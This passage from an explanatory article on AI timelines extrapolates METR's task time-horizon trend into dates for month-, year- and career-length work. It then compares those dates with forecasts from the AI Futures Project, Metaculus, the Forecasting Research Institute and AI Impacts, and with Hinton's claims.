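Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so a long horizon doesn't mean reliable work on tasks of that length. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours completes 80 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour tasks.

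In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and shows when the horizon would reach three longer spans of work.

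| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) | A 40-year career (80,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2033 |

Every date in the table comes before the end of Hinton's ten years, but none is a date for superintelligence. A system that completed half of all year-long software projects might still be poor at medicine, diplomacy or running a laboratory. METR's tasks also have clear goals and clear scoring, which much human work lacks.

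The starting point is uncertain as well. METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and it regards measurements above that as unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs to see models fail to estimate where success falls off, and the best models no longer fail often enough on those tasks. Longer tasks are slow to make because someone has to spend weeks on each one to measure how long it takes a person.

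The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds on METR's trend. It became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems code better than any person by early 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The main milestone in its forecasts is a system that can automate coding well enough to replace all of an AI company's programmers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the trend's current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

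Its forecasts also allow for AI systems that speed up AI research, and this matters more than the exact doubling time. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and 12 are needed. At a constant rate, they take 48 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they take 29 months, and even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 40 months. If each takes 10 percent longer, because the easy improvements have already been made, 12 doublings take 86 months. A few years of data aren't enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

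Hinton seems inclined to think AI progress will accelerate. According to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he thinks AI is close to *recursive self-improvement*, the stage at which systems build their successors without human help. If he is right, a forecast of ten years to superintelligence looks cautious. To hold that forecast, he would have to believe either that the last human contributions to AI research are hard to replace, or that each generation of systems will be harder to improve than the last.

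### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys give much later dates. In the largest, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 (Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts, along with *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. Its latest figures are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The figures from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, are from July 2026.

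| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test and a reading test, does well in school mathematics and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exams and programming | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
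| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, question about tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, question about occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The AI Impacts researchers asked the same population of experts about tasks and about occupations, and the median forecasts were 69 years apart. Yet an occupation consists of little more than tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. People probably picture separate skills when asked about tasks, but something like a hospital without doctors when asked about occupations. If wording can change the median by 69 years, a difference of 10 or 20 years between two surveys may reflect how the questions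 were worded rather than different expectations about AI.

The word "every" also makes the forecast dates later, because one occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date for all of them. Trend extrapolation gives earlier dates because it starts from software, which is what machines do best. The person reading the chart then decides how far the trend will extend to other work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability for that was 80 percent. Someone who agrees with it, and who gives even odds of AGI by 2050 if it does arrive before 2100, thinks there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050.

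But experts have also tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for the question about tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents had not yet seen models that reason at length. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, AI can do much better on benchmarks than in a profession, as the example of the radiologists shows.

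These surveys count against Hinton's other claim to the BBC, that "almost all experts" expect superintelligence within 20 years. Half of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI, a lower bar, in 2050 or later, even assuming it arrives this century. His own forecast of ten years falls between those of the Metaculus crowd and the two panels, closer to the crowd's.
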